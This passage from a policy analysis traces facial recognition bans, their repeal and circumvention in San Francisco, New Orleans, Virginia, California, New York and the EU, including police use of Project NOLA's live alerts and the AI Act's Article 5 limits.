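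The New York figure is harder to interpret. It comes to about 550 arrests a year in a city where police were making more than 200,000, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. Nobody knows how many of the suspects detectives would have found anyway. ABA Journal also reports that a 2018 trial on a New York bridge failed to detect a single face to the required standard. Facial recognition probably does help, mainly in cases with a clear image and no other lead, but police departments have published little that would let outsiders measure the benefit.

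### What happens when accuracy improves

Arguing about accuracy helped the campaigners in several ways. Officials who did not mind cameras could still object to a system that failed on their constituents, and the ACLU's test put members of Congress in the position of the wrongly accused. The argument also led companies to change their products. In a 2019 follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and that of Face++ from 34.5% to 4.1%. IBM's was still 17%.

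But a company can meet this objection by improving its software. A campaigner who opposes the software because it fails on Black women has little left to argue once a product identifies them accurately. Leading products now come close to doing so on good photographs. In 2024 the National Academies still found higher false match rates for racial minorities, but the disparity matters less as errors become rarer. If software wrongly flags one white person in a million and ten Black people in a million, the gap is still tenfold, but very few people of either group suffer from it. The same ratio at one in a hundred and one in ten would be intolerable.

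Facial recognition can score well in the laboratory and still fail in police work, where the image is often poor and the culprit may not be in the database. Better matching would help in some cases like Williams's, but it would not have made the line-up that followed any less worthless as evidence. An argument about errors in police procedure is therefore more durable than one about errors in the software.

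The argument from principle does not depend on test results. Katell and colleagues, who designed their toolkit for community campaigners, asked whether even a perfectly accurate system belonged in a democratic society, and a frightened public may well decide that it does.

In February 2026 Milwaukee's police commissioners learned that the department had been using facial recognition while its policy was still in draft, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). More than 60 residents attended the meeting. Bree Spencer, the commission's vice chair, said that even if the tool were "the best thing ever", residents' opposition would decide the matter for her. The chief banned it within a day. In a statement quoted in WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), the department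 called the technology useful but public trust "far more valuable". Residents had complained about errors, among other things, but the department did not accept that the tool was faulty. Because the ban is a directive from the chief, a chief can withdraw it. Cases that involved earlier searches are still in the courts, according to Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*.

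### Searches through other agencies

Police in cities with bans have also turned to substitutes. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that police in several cities believed they could still use matches that others supplied. In 2020, Pittsburgh councillor Ricky Burgess called his city's ban "window dressing" because the police could use the state's system.

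The laws in San Francisco and Austin covered facial recognition results from other agencies, but officers asked for them anyway. San Francisco's police reported to the board at least five searches that other agencies had run, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. None returned a match. A spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance. The city did not penalize the department, and the spokesman would not say whether the officers had been disciplined. Austin's police received at least 13 results from Leander, a suburb that had a contract with Clearview AI. They had asked for at least six by email, and one detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran the searches.

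Unrequested matches are harder to regulate. In 2020 a regional intelligence centre sent San Francisco police a facial recognition match in a shooting case, and prosecutors charged the man. The department said it had not asked for the search and had identified him in other ways. Chesa Boudin, the district attorney at the time, believed that officers circulated wanted notices expecting other forces to run the photos. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Because the ordinance permits unsolicited matches, it is hard for outsiders to tell which account is true. When EFF asked for documents about the department's relationship with the centre, the city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had not responded properly.

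Secure Justice sued in July 2024 and, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024), alleged many violations over four years. Still, the known total is only a handful of requests in five years, which suggests that the ban stopped most searches in San Francisco, unless Boudin was right about the notices. The public knows about the violations largely because the ordinance also required an annual report.

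### San Francisco since 2024

San Francisco's voters loosened the approval rule in March 2024. Police had previously needed the board's approval before using a new surveillance technology. Under *Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024), they can use one for up to a year before submitting a policy to the board, and can continue afterwards unless the board votes to disapprove it.

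Facial recognition is an exception to the one-year rule. The ban remained in the San Francisco Administrative Code after the vote and overrides the rest of its chapter, so a department cannot use the rule to get face search. The law is less clear on face searches of footage from drones and public safety cameras. Proposition E exempts the police department's use of these devices from the whole chapter, including the ban, and a court might have to decide whether officers could run such searches.

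San Francisco's ban was still in force in October 2025, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The article covered a bill from Matt Dorsey, a member of the board, that would make it more expensive to sue the city under the ordinance. Tim Redmond, the editor of 48 Hills, guessed in 2026 that seven of the board's eleven members would vote for it. In July 2026 the board was also due to consider auditing surveillance technology every five years instead of annually, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*. Neither proposal would change the ban's wording, but together they would make it harder for outsiders to find and challenge violations.

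## New Orleans and Virginia, bans repealed in 2022

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022. Virginia's ban on local police use took effect in July 2021 and ended a year later. Lawmakers in both places replaced the ban with conditions on use, as the security industry recommended. For about two years afterward, New Orleans police received live alerts that the new conditions prohibited.

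### Hidden use and the 2020 ban

For years, officials under two New Orleans mayors answered questions about facial recognition by saying the city did not own the software. In November 2020 the police admitted they used it through "state and federal partners", as the local news site The Lens reported in *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020). The ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, dating back to 2018, in which officers asked a state police intelligence centre to search for faces. The department had no written policy on these searches and could not say how often it made them.

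The admission came while the city council was considering a surveillance ordinance, which councilman Jason Williams had drafted with a local campaign group, Eye on Surveillance. Williams's staff had expected no trouble over banning facial recognition because they believed the city wasn't using it. The police chief, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known it was in use either, and asked for time to write a policy. Williams and another council member, Helena Moreno, answered that the city should ban the technology until a policy existed. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance told the council that the police had "been lying to us for years". Six of the seven members voted for the ordinance.

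The New Orleans ordinance banned facial recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by features such as clothing, and devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls. But according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020), the council had removed much of the original draft, which would also have banned licence plate readers and required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's camera system. New Orleans therefore had a ban like San Francisco's but lacked most of the accompanying oversight rules, including the annual reports that later exposed San Francisco's violations. The ordinance also let the city use facial recognition evidence that it had neither requested nor known about.

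### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature first passed a law allowing it. Scott Surovell, the state senator who wrote its replacement, told Metz in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that the 2021 law did not cover the state police, who could also run searches for local forces. The law probably met little opposition because legislators who wanted regulated use could vote for it and settle the terms later, and local police could still get searches done. It also passed within a year of George Floyd's murder, when limits on police surveillance were unusually popular.

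Virginia's replacement law was signed in April 2022 and took effect in July. It lets local police use facial recognition to generate leads, which they must corroborate before arresting anyone, and requires each agency to publish an annual report. The software must be at least 98% accurate across all demographic groups that NIST measures.

That requirement responds to the argument about bias, but it probably excludes few serious vendors. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) put the accuracy of leading products at 98% to 99%, so they already met the standard. Good laboratory scores also don't guarantee good results in real police searches.

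The association argued that conditions could deal with the dangers of the technology without losing its benefits. It pointed out that Virginia and New Orleans both barred police from making an arrest based on a match alone, required supervisors to review searches, and banned use of the software for surveillance. These are real protections, and the wrongful arrests in Detroit show why the first one matters, but they also let companies keep selling to police. Weiss (2022), in *Police Industry Lobbyists Push Back Against Facial Recognition Bans*, reported that developers such as Clearview AI had increased their lobbying to sell more to police.

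### The campaign for repeal in New Orleans

Homicides in New Orleans fell from 2016 to 2019 and then rose steeply. Reported homicides in the two years to May 2022 were 67% higher than in the two years before, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). The police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. Ferguson argued that the department needed technology to solve the killings, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell pressed the council to lift the ban.

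The most visible outside support came from local institutions rather than software companies. The NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred businesses and community groups, made lifting the ban one of its first demands (Verite News, *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months*, 2023). The police union's lawyer and the acting president of a property owners' association attended a press conference for the repeal (NOLA Newswire, 2022). Williams, the ban's author and by then the district attorney, told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool".

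Supporters of repeal also pointed to cases of harm. At the July hearing, Sergeant David Barnes described a suspected serial rapist whose picture the police had during the ban. Detectives eventually identified him through DNA, after another abduction and rape. In Virginia's debate, supporters of the new law cited an unsolved murder at a cash machine, where the police had photographs of suspects but little other evidence. Nobody can know whether a facial recognition search would have identified either culprit. But these cases were local and recent, while campaigners for a ban cannot name the people it spared from wrongful arrest.

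In May 2022 a coalition led by the digital rights group Fight for the Future wrote to the council. EPIC (2022), which signed the letter, summarised its arguments that the banned tools had not been shown to affect crime, raised problems of racial bias and civil liberties, and collected data that could leak. Dave (2022) reported for Reuters that ten national organisations had asked the council to strengthen the ban rather than repeal it.

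The council put off its decision on the repeal several times. Audacy's *Council punts on challenge to surveillance limits, again* reported that councilman Joe Giarrusso thought the repeal would be hard to pass, partly because an early draft gave access to city officials as well as the police. On 21 July the council passed a revised version by 4 votes to 2, and the mayor signed it a week later.

The new ordinance allowed facial recognition for 39 listed crimes, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and the police adopted a policy that took effect in October. An officer had to exhaust other ways of identifying the person and then get a supervisor's approval. The state intelligence centre ran the search, and several of its staff had to agree on a match before passing it on.

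Moreno and the two members who had voted against repeal tried to require a judge's approval. The proposal failed in July, and they dropped it in August after the city's criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. According to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), one resident asked why the council had approved something that judges did not understand. The August measure passed unanimously and required quarterly reports on every search.

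### Why the bans fell

A simple majority was enough to repeal the New Orleans ban, as it would be in San Francisco, where the ban survives. The rule mattered in New Orleans because the 2021 elections had replaced most of the council members who passed the ban. Only Moreno and Giarrusso remained, and they took opposite sides, although Moreno missed the vote. Even a ban with no end date depends on later lawmakers, who may never have heard the evidence for it.

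The police also had a lasting reason to want the tool back. New Orleans detectives had been using it for at least two years when the council banned it, whereas San Francisco's police had already stopped their tests. Each violent crime caught on camera gave the department another chance to argue that people were dying because of the ban. Vendors had a lasting interest too, since they had customers to win in every state.

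In New Orleans, the campaigners stayed involved, but the politicians moved on, above all Williams. Eye on Surveillance and the ACLU of Louisiana fought the repeal from start to finish, and national groups joined them before the vote. There is less evidence about Virginia. Dave wrote that civil liberties groups were escalating in New Orleans "after the loss in Virginia", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they made less effort in Virginia.

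Fear of crime probably mattered more than any of this. Adam Schwartz of EFF described the reversals to Metz as a "pendulum swing". But nearly all the other city bans survived, even though violent crime rose in most large American cities in those years. New Orleans had both an exceptionally high murder rate and a police force that already relied on the technology.

### The evidence on crime

The ban did not cause the rise in killings, because homicides were already increasing in 2020, when detectives could still request searches, and the ban took effect only at the end of that December. The better argument for repeal was that facial recognition would help solve murders and so prevent some future ones. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence for this.

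The reports that Moreno and her colleagues had demanded showed that the police made 15 facial recognition requests from October 2022 to July 2023, 14 to identify a Black man and one to identify a Black woman. Thirteen searches went ahead, and five returned a match. Investigators rejected two of the matches as bad, and in a third case they arrested somebody else. The other two cases were still open, so the searches had led to no arrests. Moreno's chief of staff, Andrew Tuozzolo, wrote that those who had called the technology key to solving violent crime "were wrong."

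A federal audit covering all of 2023 found much the same. One of 19 requests produced a match that helped investigators, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to make more requests because results were slow and rarely useful.

After the repeal, police ran too few official searches to have a noticeable effect on homicide. That doesn't show that facial recognition is useless, because the rules reserved it for cases where everything else had failed, which are the hardest to solve. A department that searched freely might have had more success, but it would also have exposed more people to mistakes. In 2022 sheriff's deputies in neighbouring Jefferson Parish obtained a warrant for Randal Reid over stolen luxury purses, after a face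 search wrongly identified him. Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

### Project NOLA

While the official searches produced almost nothing, officers got much faster results from a private network. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It connects more than 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and shops, whose owners pay annual fees. About 200 of the cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, can run live facial recognition. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes the control room, where a computer voice announces when a passing face matches one of about 250 people on Project NOLA's "hot lists". Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde added others himself because he believed they were involved in serious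 crime.

From 2023, city officers received the alerts on a phone app, with the person's name and location. The 2022 ordinance prohibited this use, and it appeared in none of the reports to the council. The alerts led to dozens of arrests, according to Common Dreams' summary of the Washington Post's investigation. The prohibited system therefore led to far more arrests than the permitted one, so officers had a strong reason to go around the rules.

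Officials credited the network with helping to bring down crime after 2022, but killings fell in most of the country then too, so the local decline is weak evidence. No one has published how many alerts were wrong. Lagarde said the system produces hundreds of hits on a busy day. If its false match rate were one in a million per comparison, then with a watchlist of 250, 100,000 sightings of people who aren't on it would produce about 25 false alerts. The real rate on a dark street could be much higher.

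Williams defended the arrangement by comparing Lagarde to a neighbour who looks out of the window and calls the police. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called it a "shell game" that could let the police avoid the legal limits on continuous tracking. Calo has the better argument, because neighbours don't check every passer-by against a list, and officers were not just receiving tips. Stanley (2026), writing for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes emails in which detectives sent Lagarde photographs and asked him to find people.

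### The proposal to legalise live alerts

Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor as police chief, stopped the alerts in April 2025, after a police captain raised doubts about them and while the Washington Post was requesting records. The Post published its story in May. Kirkpatrick then asked the council to loosen the law, preferably to let the city run its own live system.

Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition for missing people and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The ordinance barred its use for immigration enforcement, but a new state law, Act 399, had made it a felony for local officials to refuse federal immigration agents' requests for cooperation. This conflict persuaded councilman JP Morrell to oppose the ordinance, according to *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition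 Tech* (French, 2025). Thomas withdrew it in August 2025 after several postponements, according to *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (Axios, 2025).

Opponents of facial recognition lost in 2022, when they warned mostly of wrongful arrests and the public was afraid of murder. In 2025 they could point out that federal immigration agents were already seeking local data and that a state law might force the city to hand it over, which gave council members who trusted their own police a reason to vote no.

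The defeat left in place the 2022 rules, which prohibit live scanning. Project NOLA cut off the department's remote access to its ordinary cameras in September 2025, after crime footage reached the makers of a reality television show. It restored that access in November without the face alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

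But the pause did not end officers' use of the system. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained the emails that Stanley describes, which show officers still sending photographs for face searches in November 2025. The department dismissed his complaints, saying the requests did not count as using facial recognition. Officials had relied on a similar distinction, between owning and using, before 2020. Stanley presumes that the searches have continued, though Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

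The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft policy, would let officers use face recognition to locate people as well as identify them, if a lieutenant approves or there is an arrest warrant. It would also forbid line-ups based only on a face search, much as Detroit's settlement does. A department policy cannot override the ordinance, so the council would probably have to act before police could lawfully bring back live alerts.

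Moreno is now mayor. On 31 August 2026 the city announced that it would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing in return for help with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No."*). Eye on Surveillance had campaigned against the application. The decision does not bind the state police or federal agencies, and Project NOLA was still running face searches for them in December 2025.

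## California and New York, moratoria with an end date

A California law that kept facial recognition off police body cameras expired on 1 January 2023, three years after it took effect, because its supporters could not get a renewal through the state Senate. Its opponents only needed the extension to fail, whereas opponents of the bans in New Orleans and Virginia had to win a vote to end them. New York's restriction depended on a decision as well as a date. From December 2020, the state's schools could not use biometric technology, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints, until the state had studied it and the education commissioner had ruled on it. In 2023 the commissioner kept the prohibition on facial recognition and gave it no end date.

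### Three years as the price of passage

Phil Ting, a Democratic assemblymember from San Francisco, introduced California's Assembly Bill 1215 in February 2019. It prohibited police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on cameras that officers wear or carry, or on footage from those cameras. It also barred police from asking another agency or a company to do this for them. Police could still run facial recognition searches on images from other sources, as officers in Los Angeles had done nearly 30,000 times since 2009.

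Ting wanted the law in place before body cameras had the technology. There were no known wrongful arrests in California to cite, so the ACLU repeated its test of members of Congress, this time with state legislators. The software wrongly matched 26 of them, including Ting, according to Local News Matters (2019).

The main opposition came from police organisations, not vendors. Axon, a leading maker of body cameras, had announced in June 2019 that it would not add facial recognition for the foreseeable future, and Microsoft had refused to supply it to a Californian police agency for use in body cameras, as the ACLU of Southern California pointed out during the campaign. The Riverside Sheriffs' Association wanted the technology available for the Coachella music festival, the World Cup and the Los Angeles Olympics. *Banning Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras Will Make Californians Less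 Safe* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that it would help officers identify people quickly.

The original bill had no end date. In August Ting accepted a seven-year limit, and in September he cut it to three. He told CalMatters (2019) that senators "had a concern with the length of time". A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Police body cams shouldn't be surveillance tools* (2022), blamed pressure from the police. Both explanations can be true, since the police were lobbying the senators. The Senate then passed the bill by 22 votes to 15. It needed 21, a majority of all 40 senators, so losing two supporters would have defeated it. Ting probably needed to make a concession, though nobody can say whether seven years would have been enough.

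The law had an immediate effect in San Diego County, where more than 30 agencies shared a face recognition system that ran on 1,309 tablets and phones. Officers had made over 65,500 scans with it between 2016 and 2018. In October 2019, EFF wrote to the system's managers that the new law also covered handheld cameras, and they suspended the system on 1 January 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down*, no agency seems to have tracked how well it worked, so its users had little evidence to defend it with.

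### The vote that failed in 2022

In February 2022 Steven Bradford, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1038 to remove the moratorium's expiry date. ACLU California Action's *Talking Points SB 1038 (Bradford)* (2022) told the campaign's speakers to emphasise repeatedly that the bill continued "a protective status quo". This was good advice for persuading legislators, who are usually more comfortable keeping a rule than making one, but under existing law the moratorium would expire unless they acted.

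Staff of the Senate's public safety committee found no evidence that the law had significantly hampered the police in its first two years. Meanwhile, smash-and-grab robberies were prominent in the news, and a lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California told Dave that police departments were exploiting people's fears.

On 26 May the Senate voted 19 to 9 in favour of the bill, which fell two short of the 21 votes it needed because 12 senators did not vote. FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022) records the result as "Refused passage". The Senate agreed to let Bradford try again, but the bill moved to the inactive file the next day and never returned.

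If the 2019 law had been permanent, its opponents would have needed 21 Senate votes to repeal it, and only nine senators voted against keeping it. Some of the 12 who did not vote might have supported repeal, but they would have had to do so on the record. Because the law had an end date, a senator who wanted to offend neither the police nor the civil rights groups could let it lapse by not voting.

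### California after the lapse

Ting changed his approach in 2023. He told Wu (2023), in *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition*, that even lawmakers who had supported the three-year moratorium would not back a permanent ban. His new bill, AB 642, would have let police use facial recognition under conditions that included written policies, annual reports and the 98% accuracy score that Virginia had also chosen.

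The ACLU supported a rival bill from Assemblymember Lori Wilson, AB 1034, which would have restored the body camera prohibition for ten years. Supporters now had better evidence. *Law enforcement* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cites a 2020 Purdue University dissertation in which error rates reached 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. The committee's staff thought this unlikely to change, since officers move and body cameras have wide-angle lenses that distort faces. The committee favoured the prohibition but cut its term from ten years to three on the grounds that technology evolves quickly, even though an expiry clause had just ended the previous prohibition.

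Neither bill became law. AB 642 stalled in an Assembly committee and AB 1034 on the Senate floor, and legislators later replaced the text of AB 1034.

In 2024 Ting proposed a much narrower bill, AB 1814, which would have prohibited police from making an arrest or search based on a face match alone. People arrested in violation of it could have received up to $25,000 in damages. The police chiefs' association and the Security Industry Association supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 70 to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Law enforcement agencies* (2024).

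More than 70 civil rights groups opposed the bill, along with lawyers for people whom police had wrongly arrested after face searches. In *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder, 2024), the ACLU's lobbyist gave two reasons. Officers could easily find a second ground for an arrest, such as a line-up of lookalikes, and nearly all the known wrongful arrests had happened in places that already had the same rule. The bill would also have approved searches of state photo records, which had been a legal grey area. It failed in a Senate committee that August, the third such bill to fail in five years.

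The first objection is sound, as the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows. The second depends on whether the grey area restrains anyone, and the Los Angeles police's record suggests that it often does not. Opponents might have done better to demand the stricter rule on line-ups that Detroit accepted in its settlement, since the state ended up with no general rule. In 2023 lawmakers enacted one narrow limit, which barred cities in a speed camera trial from combining the cameras with facial recognition. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades*, a 2026 commentary, confirms that California still has no statewide restriction specific to body cameras. Police there face fewer state conditions than police in Virginia, where the legislature chose to end its ban.

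### Lockport and the New York law

In 2017 New York's education department approved a plan by the school district in Lockport, a small city near Buffalo, to add facial recognition to its security cameras. The software, from SN Technologies, looked for guns and for the faces of people the district considered a threat. According to K-12 Dive, it could alert the police immediately and trigger a lockdown. State officials delayed the project while they considered privacy rules, and the district switched the system on in January 2020.

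A false match in this system could have sent armed officers into a school to look for the wrong person. The benefit was doubtful, because the software could recognise only people already on its list, and many school attackers have been pupils nobody had identified as dangerous.

Parents in Lockport objected, as did privacy advocates and some state politicians. In June 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the education department on behalf of local parents, challenging its approval of the system. The campaign also went to the legislature, which passed a moratorium that summer. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on 22 December, according to Lieberman (2020), in *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*

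The moratorium applied not just to Lockport but to every public, private and charter school in the state. It barred them from buying or using biometric technology, except for fingerprint checks on job applicants and systems for identifying staff who had consented in writing. It would last until 1 July 2022 or until the education commissioner authorised the technology, "whichever occurs later". The state's technology office first had to publish a report on twelve topics, including privacy and civil rights. The legislature passed the moratorium over the objections of the New York School Boards Association, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

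In a state survey reported by Campus Security Today (2023), 22% of districts planned to use facial recognition and another 54% were open to it, mainly for security.

The report came out on 7 August 2023, 13 months after the July 2022 date, and the moratorium stayed in force throughout. It listed the risk of more false positives for children, women and people of colour, and noted that schools could use the software without parents' consent. It also found little information about real cases where the technology had helped prevent violence. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools* called the report "equivocating", but the commissioner, Betty Rosa, made a clear decision. Her order of 27 September, published by the New York State Education Department (2023), forbids schools to buy or use facial recognition "unless and until" a commissioner issues a new order.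 Schools that had bought it with money from a state technology fund before the moratorium had to stop using it and certify that they had.

The order let each school decide whether to use other biometrics, but schools must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The Security Industry Association was therefore right to announce that New York had lifted a ban, and Associated Press' *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) was also right that the state had imposed one.

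### Expiry by date and expiry by decision

A moratorium with a fixed end date lapses if nobody acts, while one that requires a decision to end it stays in force. Under a clause like California's, New York's moratorium would have ended on 1 July 2022, more than a year before the study was published. Its supporters would have had to win an extension that spring, when it was hard to argue against school security because a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A city that issues a temporary order against licence plate cameras faces the same choice between a fixed end date and a required decision.

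Supporters of sunset clauses say that they force lawmakers to reconsider a law as the technology changes. California's lawmakers did reconsider theirs, and the staff found no sign that it had hurt policing, but it lapsed because a dozen senators did not vote. New York's arrangement had the opposite fault, because nobody could force a decision. Schools that wanted fingerprint readers had to wait until September 2023, when Rosa concluded that the concerns about fingerprint identification were minimal.

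The states also gave the decision to different people. Renewal in California needed majorities in both houses and the governor's signature, and police associations could lobby every legislator involved. In New York, one appointed commissioner decided after a study of topics set by law. This protected the restriction from a hostile vote, but a later commissioner could lift it alone.

Opposition was also weaker in New York. More than 20 police organisations opposed the 2023 attempt to restore California's prohibition, and they could tell legislators about crimes that facial recognition had helped to solve elsewhere. New York's school boards and security companies could point to few examples of the technology protecting a school. Dependence on the technology explains less in these two states than it did in New Orleans, because San Diego's police had given up their devices in 2020 and most New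 York school districts, unlike Lockport, had only planned to use the technology or shown interest in it.

The two laws differed in their default, in who decided and in the strength of their opponents, so comparing the two states cannot show which difference caused the different outcomes. An official with close ties to the police, asked to rule on body cameras, might have approved them within a month, and requiring a decision would then have given no protection. The vote on SB 1038 is better evidence about defaults, because it concerns one law, one set of lobbyists and one group of senators. The prohibition had too little support to be renewed, but its opponents also had far fewer votes than they would have needed to repeal it.

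## The European Union and Britain, a partial ban and no ban

The European Union forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, except for a short list of purposes in countries whose own law allows it. Britain has no statute on facial recognition, and its police have greatly expanded live scanning since 2020. Official bodies in both places considered a complete halt in 2019 or 2020, when most police use was still experimental.

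### The five-year moratorium that disappeared

The EU's version began inside the European Commission, which drafts the bloc's laws. On 17 January, Stolton (2020) reported in *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'* that a leaked policy paper on AI contained a temporary ban. According to the passage quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, the ban would have stopped companies and governments from using facial recognition in public spaces for "a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)" while the Commission worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

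Even this draft had exceptions, which might have covered research and "security projects", according to Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology*. The phrase "security projects" could describe most police use. Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, reported that Commission officials were also unsure about the ban, calling it a far-reaching measure that might hold back the technology.

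Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a conference in Brussels on 20 January that governments should regulate facial recognition soon, and that a waiting period might come first. Google had already decided not to sell a general facial recognition service, so it would have lost less business from a pause than its rivals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, opposed a ban because he did not want to stop uses such as finding missing children. He preferred narrower rules.

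The Commission published the finished paper on 19 February without the moratorium and promised a public debate about which circumstances, if any, could justify using the technology. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports the reaction of campaigners, who wanted the EU to prevent deployment until it understood the effects.

The moratorium would have covered companies, unlike the later ban on live police use. But it would have had an end date, like California's, and could have lapsed by 2026.

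### Reclaim Your Face

Campaigners then asked for a permanent ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, led a coalition called Reclaim Your Face. The coalition had 22 member groups in January 2021, according to EUbusiness, and used a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission. Organisers of such a petition need a million signatures within a year, with a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must respond but does not have to propose a law.

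The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January. The organisers asked for a permanent end to "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Wahl, 2021) notes that they wanted the rule to cover development as well as use, and private bodies as well as public ones. The wording left open whether a camera looking for one named suspect counts as targeted. A government could say that it does, but campaigners replied that such a camera is indiscriminate because it has to scan every passer-by to find that suspect.

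The coalition began collecting signatures in February. Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future* tied the launch to the AI law that the Commission was preparing. The campaign had 31,284 signatures by the end of the month, but only about 80,000 when collection closed, or 8% of the target. One obstacle was the form, which asked for personal data that an ordinary petition does not require because, as Reclaim Your Face explained to visitors, national authorities had to verify every signature. That is awkward for a privacy campaign, although other initiatives have reached a million signatures under similar rules.

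The coalition had more success with institutions. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that recognises people in public spaces by their faces, gait, voices or other traits. They argued such systems would end anonymity in those places. Regulators normally enforce conditions on a technology and seldom ask lawmakers to prohibit it.

### How the full ban became a partial one

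The Commission had published its proposed AI Act two months earlier, in April 2021. The draft prohibited live facial recognition by police in public places but included exceptions for serious crime, terrorism and missing children. From then on, campaigners tried to remove exceptions from the draft law.

Campaigners persuaded the European Parliament. On 14 June 2023 its members voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that banned live biometric identification in public by anyone, for any purpose. Police could have searched recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. The 499 votes were for the whole Act, so support for the ban itself was lower, but members had rejected a centre-right amendment to bring back exceptions to the ban.

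The Parliament could not pass the law without the agreement of the member states' governments, which run or oversee the police and wanted to keep the exceptions. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The Parliament gave up the full ban on live use and in return kept other prohibitions, including one on building databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its product.

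The governments' argument for exceptions deserves weight. If a child has been abducted or police know that an armed attacker is heading for a station, minutes matter, and a camera that recognises the person could save lives. Few ministers would want to explain after an attack why the law had forbidden its use. Campaigners objected that cameras and software installed for emergencies would be available for lesser purposes whenever a government changed the rules. An exception therefore has to be judged partly by how easily a government can widen it.

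### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and its rule on live facial recognition has applied since 2 February 2025. The rule covers "real-time" identification at a distance for law enforcement in places open to the public. Real-time includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few seconds. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks such as passport gates. Shops' own use of facial recognition falls mainly under data protection law, and the Act exempts national security work entirely.

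Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or searching for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

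These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing live use, and that law may allow less than the Act does. If a country's parliament passes no such law, the prohibition stays in force, as New York's did for schools.

In a country with such a law, the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must limit each use by time, place and the people sought, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify regulators of each use, and may not take a decision that harms someone solely because of a match. Council members in New Orleans proposed requiring a judge's prior approval, but then dropped the requirement.

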